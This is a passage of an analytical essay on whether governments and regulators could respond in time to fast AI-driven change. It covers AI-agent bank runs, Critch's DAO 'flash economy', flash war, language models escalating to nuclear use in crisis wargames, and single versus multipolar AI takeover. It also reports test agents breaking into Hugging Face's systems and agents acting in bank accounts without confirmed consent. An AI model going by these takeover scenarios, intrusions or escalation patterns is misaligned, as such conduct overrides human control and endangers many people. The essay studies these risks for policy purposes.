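The audit trail, a single record of every order, is a tool for detection. After the 2010 crash, investigators had to piece together records from many separate exchanges and firms. The SEC proposed the audit trail within three weeks of the crash, but putting it in place took another ten years because the agency and the exchanges argued over design and cost, and the exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019.

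According to the criminal complaint, the exchange had already questioned Sarao's orders and sent him a warning on the day of the crash, but almost five years passed before his arrest. The judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home confinement.

These long delays make the regulators look slower than they were. The temporary pauses stayed in force until the price limits replaced them, so investors had some protection from June 2010. The most important figure for the response-time test is the time to the first measure that works, which was about five weeks here. That would be early in a process that lasts six months.

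### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies were originally due to comply with these duties from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain products. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline, postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

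The first high-risk duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. In Critch's fast story, getting from a new digital currency to factories that build factories takes about a sixth of that time. The technology also changed during the negotiations. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, which contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them.

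Legislators chose some of the delay. The Act's bans on a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring, applied six months after it entered into force. Legislators gave companies longer to prepare for the high-risk duties, and postponed those duties partly because the technical standards were late. In an emergency, they could have set earlier dates. The 32 months of negotiation over the text would have been harder to shorten, because 27 governments and a parliament had to settle what they wanted.

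Agreements between countries from different blocs can take even longer. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on controlling AI in November 2027. He announced this on 30 November 2026, about a year before the planned signing. After signing, each country would still have to carry out its promises. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

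### Silicon Valley Bank and faster runs

Governments have acted much faster in financial emergencies. On the evening of 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served many American technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, the next day. On 10 March they were trying to withdraw another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank. On the evening of Sunday 12 March, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit of $250,000.

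The guarantee came four days after the announcement and needed no new law, because a 1991 statute lets the three institutions protect all depositors if they agree that a bank's failure threatens the financial system. The guarantee came too late to save the bank. It reassured customers of many other banks, but First Republic Bank still failed seven weeks later.

The slow part of the response came before the run. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses at the bank but had not made it correct them quickly enough. For much of that time, the bank was growing fast and making money, and supervisors used their powers too cautiously while business seemed good.

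Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led that review, now expects AI agents to make bank runs faster. He discussed the danger in Milan on 16 November 2026, giving his personal view rather than the Federal Reserve's, in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), his fourth speech in a year devoted exclusively to AI. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer. An agent could notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move the money immediately, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). If many customers used similar agents, runs could develop within minutes, before banks could manage their cash or regulators could step in.

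Phones and social media had already sped up the run on Silicon Valley Bank, as BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* notes. Customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank that failed in 2008, took about ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in roughly ten hours, or $70 million a minute. If AI agents moved the same sum in 20 minutes, the rate would be $2.1 billion a minute.

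A faster bank run would be more dangerous mainly because agents would turn to the next bank before officials had dealt with the first. It would not necessarily drain more money from one bank, because a bank can pay out only the cash it has or can borrow. Silicon Valley Bank was already overdrawn by almost $1 billion at the end of the first day of its run in 2023. Officials had a weekend to prepare their guarantee, when many large payments could not go through. Four months later, the Federal Reserve started an instant payment service that runs at all hours, though it limits the size of each payment.

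Crosman reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) that technical obstacles and customers' inertia make a bank run by AI agents unlikely any time soon. Most people leave their money where it is, even if another bank pays more. But regulators hope that agents will change this habit. In July 2026, a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) listed low switching among the problems that agents could help to solve, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). An agent that can reliably find its owner a better rate could also join a run.

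The technical obstacles may also be weakening. Barr said large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and could not confirm that the customers had agreed. He did not say how many attempts the banks had found.

### Old powers and new rules

The guarantee at Silicon Valley Bank was quick partly because Congress had decided 32 years earlier who could grant it. Emergency bans on short selling can be quick for the same reason, since the regulator already has the power to impose them. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, and governments sometimes blame this practice for falling prices. Four days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, the SEC used its emergency powers to ban short sales of about 800 financial companies' shares. It also wrote a permanent rule restricting short sales, but firms did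 not have to follow it until February 2011.

The table compares both routes for three problems.

| Problem | Existing powers | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Falling bank shares, September 2008 | Temporary ban on short sales: 4 days | Permanent restrictions: 2 years 5 months |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Cancelled trades: same evening | Price limits: 2 years 11 months |
| Unregulated "buy now, pay later" loans in Britain, after an official review in February 2021 | Fairer contract terms at four lenders: 1 year | Full regulation: 5 years 5 months |

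In each case, using an existing power had a narrower effect. Cancelling trades did nothing to prevent the next crash, and the four lenders changed only some of their terms. A fast decision can also be wrong. A few months after the short-selling ban, Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman in 2008, said the commission probably would not impose it again. Economists who studied the ban found that it made the affected shares more expensive to trade.

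Exchanges can act even faster than governments. On 8 March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours and passed $100,000 a tonne. The exchange halted trading at 8.15 a.m. and cancelled that morning's trades. The halt took effect immediately because the exchange did not need a judge's permission. Two trading firms sued over the cancellations, and the Court of Appeal upheld the exchange's decision in October 2024, more than two and a half years later. The FCA later fined the exchange £9.2 million over its handling of the crisis. The exchange had been slow to halt trading because the junior staff on duty overnight did not know how to recognise a disorderly market.

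The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has drawn a similar distinction between rules and powers. "Legislation will never keep up," he said on 24 June 2026, in a speech published as the FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. He still wanted detailed rules in some areas, but thought traditional rule-making would no longer work in others, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026). He gave the example of buy now, pay later lenders, which took around six years to come under full FCA regulation, although the FCA acted before then.

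The FCA must consult the industry before it makes a rule, which can take several months, according to City AM's *FCA chief*. So it increasingly relies on firms' general duty to treat customers well. It used this duty to reduce the cost of paying for insurance in instalments, and says customers save £157 million a year. But the director of a consumer group told City AM that the Treasury is pressing the FCA to put growth first and deal with misconduct in private conversations. The FCA may therefore prefer its existing powers partly because of political pressure, as well as because they are faster to use.

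FCA officials have expressed different views on whether the regulator needs new powers. Sheldon Mills, an executive director, said in July that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up with AI. In October, Rathi told a parliamentary committee that the FCA was not asking for new powers yet and wanted to make full use of its existing ones, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). But he accepted that Parliament might eventually have to extend the FCA's reach, because AI tools that give general financial information currently fall outside regulation.

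The main weakness of existing powers is that they are fast only within limits legislators have already set, and changing those limits can take years. For example, a regulator with wide powers over banks could not order a DAO to stop mining copper.

### Noticing what agents are doing

Officials have to notice that something is wrong before they can use any power. From 11 to 13 July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

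Identifying the likely source took nine days from the first event, which is fast compared with 150 days of deal-making, but this case was easier in some ways. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and had strong reason to investigate, and one company ran all the agents. A company that receives a profitable offer from a DAO has no similar reason to ask who sent it.

Regulators often rely on surveys to learn about less dramatic changes. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in British finance in October 2026, two years after the third. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The DAOs' rise in Critch's story could happen entirely between two such surveys. The FCA plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses.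 That would speed up detection, but the reports would not cover DAO deals that work as intended.

Most officials had received some general warning. In a survey for the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. But officials can't determine from a general worry which company to inspect or what to forbid.

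### When countries compete to loosen rules

Regulators can also notice a problem, demand the right information and still give way. This happens in version 1c of the production web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the version in which banks adapt. Governments require the companies and their banks to report what they spend, how the spending serves their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. These reports should let regulators detect problems, but the companies move to countries that require less disclosure, and stricter countries must then loosen their rules or lose influence.

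Politicians already use this argument. In September 2026, after OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face intrusion, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (Digital Journal, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). Concern about Europe's competitiveness was also one reason the EU decided to postpone its high-risk duties.

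Countries do not always loosen their rules. Critch cites research that found historical races to the top and to the middle, with results that varied by industry. A large market's strict rules can also spread to other countries. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. This works because companies want to keep their European customers. Companies in a production web trade mostly with each other, so they have less to lose if a country bars them from selling to its consumers.

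The faster its rivals grow, the further a country with strict rules falls behind. Suppose a country keeps its growth at 3% a year while its rivals double their output in a year. Its economy shrinks relative to theirs by 28% in six months and by almost half in a year. If the rivals grow by 30% a year instead, its relative size falls by 11% in six months and takes three years to halve. A government could probably defend a six-month restriction if rivals were growing by 30% a year, but would find it much harder if they were doubling their output.

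In the fast story, production hardly changes in the first six months, so a country that restricted DAOs then would give up little output. Competition between countries therefore explains why governments fail in the slow story better than it explains why they fail in the early months of the fast one.

### The first 150 days

Officials have more time at the start of the fast story than its name suggests. On day 60 there are only dozens of DAOs, and they depend on deals with people at ordinary companies. Authorities have acted against new technology in a similar time. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to order a temporary block on ChatGPT 120 days after its release, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes.

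Governments have also stopped digital currencies before they spread. In October 2019, the SEC persuaded a court to halt a currency weeks before the messaging company Telegram planned to launch it. Facebook announced a currency called Libra in June 2019, and within two weeks leading members of Congress asked the company to stop work on it. Libra never launched. GasCoin might meet less resistance, because American policy towards digital currencies has since become much friendlier.

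Critch answers that the DAOs, unlike a pandemic, appear beneficial. The British Parliament passed an emergency coronavirus law within a week in March 2020, when the danger was plain. Many existing powers also require some sign of harm. American competition authorities look mainly for harm to consumers, who in the story receive free goods. Securities regulators look for lies and stolen secrets, but the DAO-run news sites publish true information that DAOs worked out themselves. Bank supervisors look for losses, but the DAOs' partners are profitable. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank hesitated even though they knew of real weaknesses.

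This answer is strong but incomplete. Facebook promised that Libra would offer cheap payments to people without bank accounts, but officials objected because they saw a threat to their control of money. GasCoin could provoke the same fear. Some duties also apply whether or not anyone suspects harm. An investor must disclose a large shareholding, and a mining company usually needs a permit for a new mine. If officials are slow to issue a permit, the mine has to wait, so the delay helps them keep control.

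Officials who decide to act may still find nobody to give an order to. In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, software that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the sanctions law, which dates from 1977, did not cover the parts of the software that nobody could own or change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later. Critch's DAOs are easier to act against, because they need mining, construction and robotics companies, which have managers, offices and licences.

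If officials became worried on day 60 and took five weeks to act, as the SEC did after the flash crash, an order that stopped these companies from working for DAOs would take effect around day 95. If officials didn't become worried until day 150, the order would take effect around day 185, when the guarded facilities would still be under construction. A new rule that took as long as the price limits of 2013 would arrive about two years after the factories had started to cover the Earth.

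## Flash war

A flash war is an escalation between automated military systems that happens faster than leaders can intervene. As in a flash economy, nobody plans the outcome.

### Critch's two versions

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, countries A and B each develop AI to monitor the other's arsenal, hoping to deter an attack. In the automatic version, both countries set their systems to annihilate the enemy and its allies if they perceive an attack. Country A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

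In the version with human officers, the systems only report what they detect. The officers have public instructions to retaliate with everything they have if a system reports an attack. Country A's system malfunctions and gives one team of officers a false report, and the war again kills everyone.

Critch argues that both versions rest on deterring major threats with major threats. A country publishes its instructions to convince the enemy that retaliation is certain. The more reliably its officers obey, the better this works, but the less they protect against a false alarm.

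Suppose that each country's system has a 1% chance per year of reporting an attack that isn't happening. If retaliation is automatic, the chance of war within 50 years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If officers reject nine out of ten false alarms, the chance drops to about 10%. If they reject only one in ten, it is about 60%, almost as high as with no officers.

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation in 1985 with a system called Perimeter. It allowed a small crew in a bunker to launch the country's missiles if leaders had activated the system in a crisis, sensors had then detected nuclear explosions, and contact with the high command had failed. Designers had also considered a version without the crew.

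Critch accepts that people could call such a war an accident, and that more reliable detection would make it less likely. But a malfunction kills everyone only because both countries have threatened annihilation, distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate. He thinks a slower war would give peacemakers more chances to step in, though it could still end in extinction. In his example, both sides of a world war reluctantly build ever deadlier robots until everyone is dead.

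### From the stock market to the battlefield

The term "flash war" is most closely associated with Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, who derived it from "flash crash". In an article excerpted on the website of his think tank, CNAS (2018), he pointed out that regulators can halt trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, but that nothing comparable exists on a battlefield. He made the same comparison in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

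Scharre thinks armed forces may remove people from decisions because they fear a faster opponent, not necessarily because they want to. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, cites Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if a competitor's machines make worse but faster decisions. In 2016, Work said that the United States would let machines decide only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. He conceded that competition might force it to go further.

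Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, developed the argument in more detail. They define autonomous weapons as systems that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Their account of how such weapons could start or escalate a war has four parts:

1. **Warning time is short.** Ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers take several hours. If two swarms of armed drones face each other at close range, their software has to react within a fraction of a second.
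2. **Each side's response triggers the other's.** A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a fault can look like an attack. One swarm evades or fires, and the other swarm's software responds to that. Neither country can test the combination in advance.
3. **Both sides feel pressure to strike first.** Weapons that wait may be destroyed before they can fire.
4. **There is no referee.** An exchange can impose a pause on every trader, but no authority can do that to two countries at war.

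Altmann and Sauer illustrate the second part with two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million in 2011. One program set its price just below the other seller's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, so a book that started at $100 would have reached the final price after about 52 rounds. Neither rule was dangerous without the other. The price rose over weeks, nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually noticed. Two swarms that each answered force with 27% more force could go through 52 rounds in seconds.

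The pressure to strike first depends on how much a country would lose by waiting. If a government cares only about its own losses, it will strike first when

probability that the enemy is about to attack > loss if it strikes first ÷ loss if the enemy does.

If the government would lose 80 units by striking first and 100 by being struck first, it needs to be more than 80% sure that the enemy will attack before it strikes. If swarms could destroy most of the enemy's weapons in a surprise attack, the government might lose only 30 units by striking first, and the threshold would fall to 30%. The enemy can do the same calculation, which gives each side another reason to expect an attack. Altmann and Sauer note that their escalation mechanism does not apply when only one side has such weapons.

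*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus (2023)* doubts that war will become this fast, and jokes that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are adopting AI quickly, but not for decisions about nuclear weapons. Authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to hand such decisions to AI, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

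This objection is strong against Critch's automatic version but weaker against Altmann and Sauer's account, in which a war can start with ordinary weapons and spread. Drones might threaten missile submarines or the antennas that carry launch orders, and a leader who had never delegated anything would then have to decide very quickly whether to use nuclear weapons or risk losing them.

### What people did in 1979 and 1983

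On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system by mistake. Officers held an emergency conference and contacted the radar and satellite stations that would have detected real missiles. None had detected any, and after about six minutes the officers concluded there was no attack. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, as had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of such errors.

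Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The system rated the alert at its highest level of confidence, and protocol required Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer near Moscow, to report an attack at once. Instead he told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new. He had no proof until minutes later, when ground radar still showed nothing. Sunlight on clouds had registered on the satellites as a missile launch.

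The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, considers it almost certain that the Soviet Union would have retaliated if Petrov had reported an attack. That may be too strong, because senior officers could still have disagreed with him and ground radar could have shown no attack. But he removed one source of pressure on leaders who would have had only minutes to decide.

The officers in 1979 used the minutes they had to check other sensors. Such a check is valuable even if the sensors are imperfect. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the daily chance of an attack in peacetime is one in 100,000, an alarm has only a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might be one in 100, and an alarm would then have a 91% chance of being real. If a second sensor that detects 99% of attacks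 then shows nothing, that chance falls to about 9%. A system that had to respond before the second sensor's reading arrived would have to act on the 91% estimate.

Software could also compare two sensors, and do it much faster than people can. Petrov's judgement would have been harder to automate, because he asked whether the United States would attack with only five missiles, and a designer would have had to anticipate that question.

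These cases show that people in the loop can prevent a disaster if they have time, independent information and the freedom to doubt the machine. Critch's officers have orders to retaliate on the machine's report, so they lack at least that freedom. The record also makes people look more reliable than they may be, because anyone studying Cold War alarms lives in a world where none of them led to nuclear war. If officers mistakenly launched after one in ten serious false alarms, there would still be a 59% chance that five such alarms passed without a launch.

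The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania is more pessimistic about human oversight. It argues that a person in the loop may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt the systems on all sides. Human intervention might even make matters worse by adding uncertainty. If only one side pauses, for example, the other may see the pause as a chance to attack or as a sign that its opponent is preparing something.

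### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have also tested whether AI models show restraint in simulated crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some tendency to escalate. The same year, Max Lamparth and co-authors compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, according to a summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). All these models are now obsolete, and Payne notes that such studies usually relied on single decisions or simplified games.

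Payne's own experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

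The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, and how often it won. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use against military targets in the disputed area, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
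| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The figures for all-out war come from only three cases. Gemini chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose actions that were already extreme, and a feature that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one escalated them to all-out war. Both sides made nuclear threats or sent similar signals in 95% of games, but this figure does not measure how often they used nuclear weapons.

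No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After an opponent's nuclear threat or attack, the models de-escalated only 25% of the time.

In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This suggests that a model that seems cautious when it has plenty of time may not be cautious when rushed. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

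In 86% of games, at least one accident changed a model's choice, and only that model could identify it as an accident. Some models then chose to exploit the impression of recklessness this gave. A malfunction in a real crisis could create the same problem, because the other side would see the action without knowing its cause.

The main objection is that a game differs from a military command system. The models played national leaders, and some scenarios included a warning that their opportunity might never return. Every game had a winner, and no real people died. A real command system would have sensors, staff officers, legal advisers and a chain of people who could question an order, and its AI would more likely summarise reports than choose nuclear targets. Payne himself says simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

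The games also provide little evidence about speed, because the turns did not run on a real clock, and they are weak evidence about how likely a war is. They are good evidence that designers can't rely on a language model to back down by default. An adviser that never suggests a concession could mislead a leader with ten minutes to decide.

### Promises of human control

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

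Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that Trump said he and Xi wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them.

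A promise of human control would rule out Critch's automatic version but allow the version with officers. To rule out both, governments would also have to promise something like a minimum decision time or a check against a second kind of sensor. A country might resist such a promise because an enemy could exploit the delay.

Talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly since they began in 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, which works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. Altmann and Sauer counted 19 governments in favour of a ban in 2017. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on such weapons, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, but the resolution is not binding.

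Altmann and Sauer support a ban, and also consider a narrower agreement between the leading military powers that could keep rival swarms apart or forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They doubt that countries would accept the loss of military capability.

Checking compliance would be difficult in either case. A remotely controlled drone can look just like an autonomous one, and its owner could change the software minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer therefore suggest that each weapon keep a secure record of its sensor data and its operator's commands. After a suspicious attack, an international body could demand the record. Such records might deter cheating, but they would not stop a flash war that had already started.

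### Hotlines and the new incident channel

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader took almost 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. Such lines can help when leaders have minutes or hours, but not when swarms react in a fraction of a second.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments published almost the same terms, although the American text calls the technology "super intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the aims included preventing misunderstandings and exchanging methods for testing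 models before release.

A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on which incidents to pass on. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

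The channel could prevent a war if one government noticed that its own system had malfunctioned and warned the other in time. It would be less useful if that government did not know what had happened or the other side did not believe the warning. The other side might also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

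In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. The two countries had a direct military line, but India did not publicly admit the mistake until two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate. Its commanders had time to see that a single missile had landed and no others followed, whereas an automatic system might not have waited to find out.

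### War compared with the flash economy

A flash war could start with far fewer changes to the world than a flash economy would need. Nine countries already have about 12,000 nuclear warheads, so machines would not have to take over trade, buy companies or double industrial output first. Limits on building factories would matter in a long war, such as Critch's war of robots, but not in one that used existing weapons.

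The consequences are also harder to reverse. Exchanges could cancel trades after the 2010 crash, but nobody can undo a missile strike, so the damage may be irreversible within minutes of the first mistake. A government that takes five weeks to act might still stop DAOs from opening mines, but it would need to decide years in advance how to handle a flash war.

On the other hand, war has far fewer actors. Nine nuclear-armed countries form 36 pairs, and each pair could in principle have a direct line and its own agreement. A thousand automated firms form 499,500 pairs, and new firms can join at any time. Governments also know who commands their rivals' forces, whereas a company may not know who controls the DAO that sends it an offer. Cheap autonomous drones could weaken this advantage because many more states and armed groups could obtain them.

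Leaders also have stronger reasons to accept limits on automated war. A company that automates its purchasing may gain customers, while a president who lets software launch missiles gives up the office's most important decision. The DAOs in Critch's story also give people houses and food, which makes the danger easy to overlook. But governments already know that nuclear war would be a disaster, and even bitter rivals have agreed on ways to avoid one. Governments have found it much harder to give up weapons that might help them win a smaller war, and automated systems will probably first fight each other in smaller wars.

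## Many fast systems compared with one

The best-known story of AI takeover has only one system in it. In a world much like today's, a developer builds an AI that improves itself until it is better than people at everything, and it takes control before anyone can respond. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized this story, which researchers often call "brain in a box". Clarke and Martin describe the flash economy as one multipolar version of the story. The table compares the two using Clarke and Martin's variables.

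| | Brain in a box | Flash economy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Sudden jump in ability | Jump over several months |
| Number of systems | One | Several |
| Misalignment | Outer or inner | Outer |
| Competitive pressure | Mainly before release, when a race may lead developers to neglect safety | Strong after release too, because the systems bring large benefits and states fear falling behind |
| Point of no return | When the system has become superintelligent | By the second year, when people depend on the machines and cannot defeat their defences |

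Inner misalignment means a system learns a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. An AI trained to raise production might come to value its own influence because influence helped it score well in training. Clarke and Martin suspect most people who find the single-system story plausible worry more about this kind of failure. They doubt the kind of misalignment would matter much once a system had taken over, but before then, people might be able to bargain with a system whose goal they understood, or threaten that goal.

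Taking over also requires different abilities in the two stories. The single system starts with almost nothing and must defeat everyone, perhaps by manipulating people, breaking into computers or inventing weapons. The systems in a flash economy can be less capable when they take over, because customers and business partners have already given them money, factories and machines.

### Why several systems might survive

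Several systems can prevail only if rivals can copy the leader in time. If CoinMart had kept its bargaining program secret, Critch's story might have had one very rich company instead of dozens of DAOs.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch accepts that a single system could also cover the Earth with factories. He thinks this may be more likely with several systems, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. That is a good argument about how rivals would behave, but it does not show that several would remain, because competition that eliminates slow producers can also leave only one fast producer.

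One of Critch's three factory-building DAOs expands faster than the other two. At the speed he describes, even a small difference in growth rate would matter. If two DAOs start at the same size, and one doubles every 9.3 hours while the other grows 5% more slowly, the faster one gains about 1.3 extra doublings in ten days, making it nearly two and a half times as large as the other.

Copying a leader's software may also be easier than matching its other assets. A rival could download a leaked program in an hour but would still need computers to run it, and the leader could use its profits to buy those computers first.

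### What a three-month lead is worth

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to defeat all opposition. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a "soft", or gradual, takeoff could still give one project such an advantage. A lead of a few months can matter much more when everyone is progressing quickly than when technology changes slowly.

If ability grows at a steady rate, then

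leader's ability ÷ rival's ability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

A three-month lead makes the leader 2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 2³ = 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. The same formula applies to factories, so in an industrial economy that doubles about once a year, a three-month lead in construction would give only 19% more output. A decisive lead would more likely come from software or weapons design, which could improve faster.

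The main reply to Kokotajlo is that rivals speed up too. If better AI made copying, hiring and spying 12 times as fast along with everything else, a three-month lead would shrink to about a week. With a doubling time of one month, the leader would again be only 19% ahead. Clarke and Martin expect a result between these extremes. They think AI research would speed up more than the spread of its results, which depends more on people and institutions. If the lead shrank from three months to one, for example, the leader would be twice as capable as its rivals. Faster takeoff therefore makes a single winner more likely, though by a very uncertain amount.

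Growth might also stop being steady. Martin has proposed a simple equation for the ability *I* of an AI system:

rate of change of *I* = *cI* + *f*(*I*) × *I*².

The first term is exponential progress driven by people. The second is the system's contribution to its own improvement, and *f* rises as AI takes over more of the research. When the second term dominates, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so a fixed lead in months becomes a growing lead in ability.

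Suppose that only the second term matters and *f* is constant. Time *t* is in months, ability starts at 1, and the units are such that

*I* = 12 / (12 − *t*).

A leader three months ahead of its rival is 1.33 times as capable in month 3, twice as capable in month 9, four times as capable in month 11 and seven times as capable two weeks later. The formula gives infinite capability in month 12, which is impossible, so some limit must end this kind of growth. If the limit comes early, rivals can still catch up.

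Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945. Martin thinks this advantage was not decisive because the country had too few bombs and might not have been able to deliver enough of them to Soviet cities. He thinks the American forces of 1965, with hundreds of long-range missiles, could have dictated terms to the world of the late 1940s. By that comparison, a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was too short, but a lead closer to two decades would have been enough.

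Clarke and Martin mention a historical case that points the other way. In 1920 Hitler controlled a tiny fraction of the world's resources, yet within about 20 years he had enough power to cause tens of millions of deaths. He gained much of it by taking over an existing state, which is closer to how a manipulative AI might proceed than to winning an industrial race. But a coalition of other states defeated him, so he never had a decisive advantage.

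### Dividing the Earth

The fastest DAO in Critch's story agrees to share the Earth and space with its two rivals to avoid conflict. War is destructive, so each side should prefer a peaceful division that gives it at least as much as it expects to win by fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational opponents might still fail to agree on such a division. One reason he gave is a shift in power, which would be extreme in this story.

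In a simple example, only two DAOs want the same territory, which is worth 100 units. The leader has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. On average, war is worth 50 units to the leader and 30 to its rival, so both would be better off with any split that gives the leader between 50 and 70.

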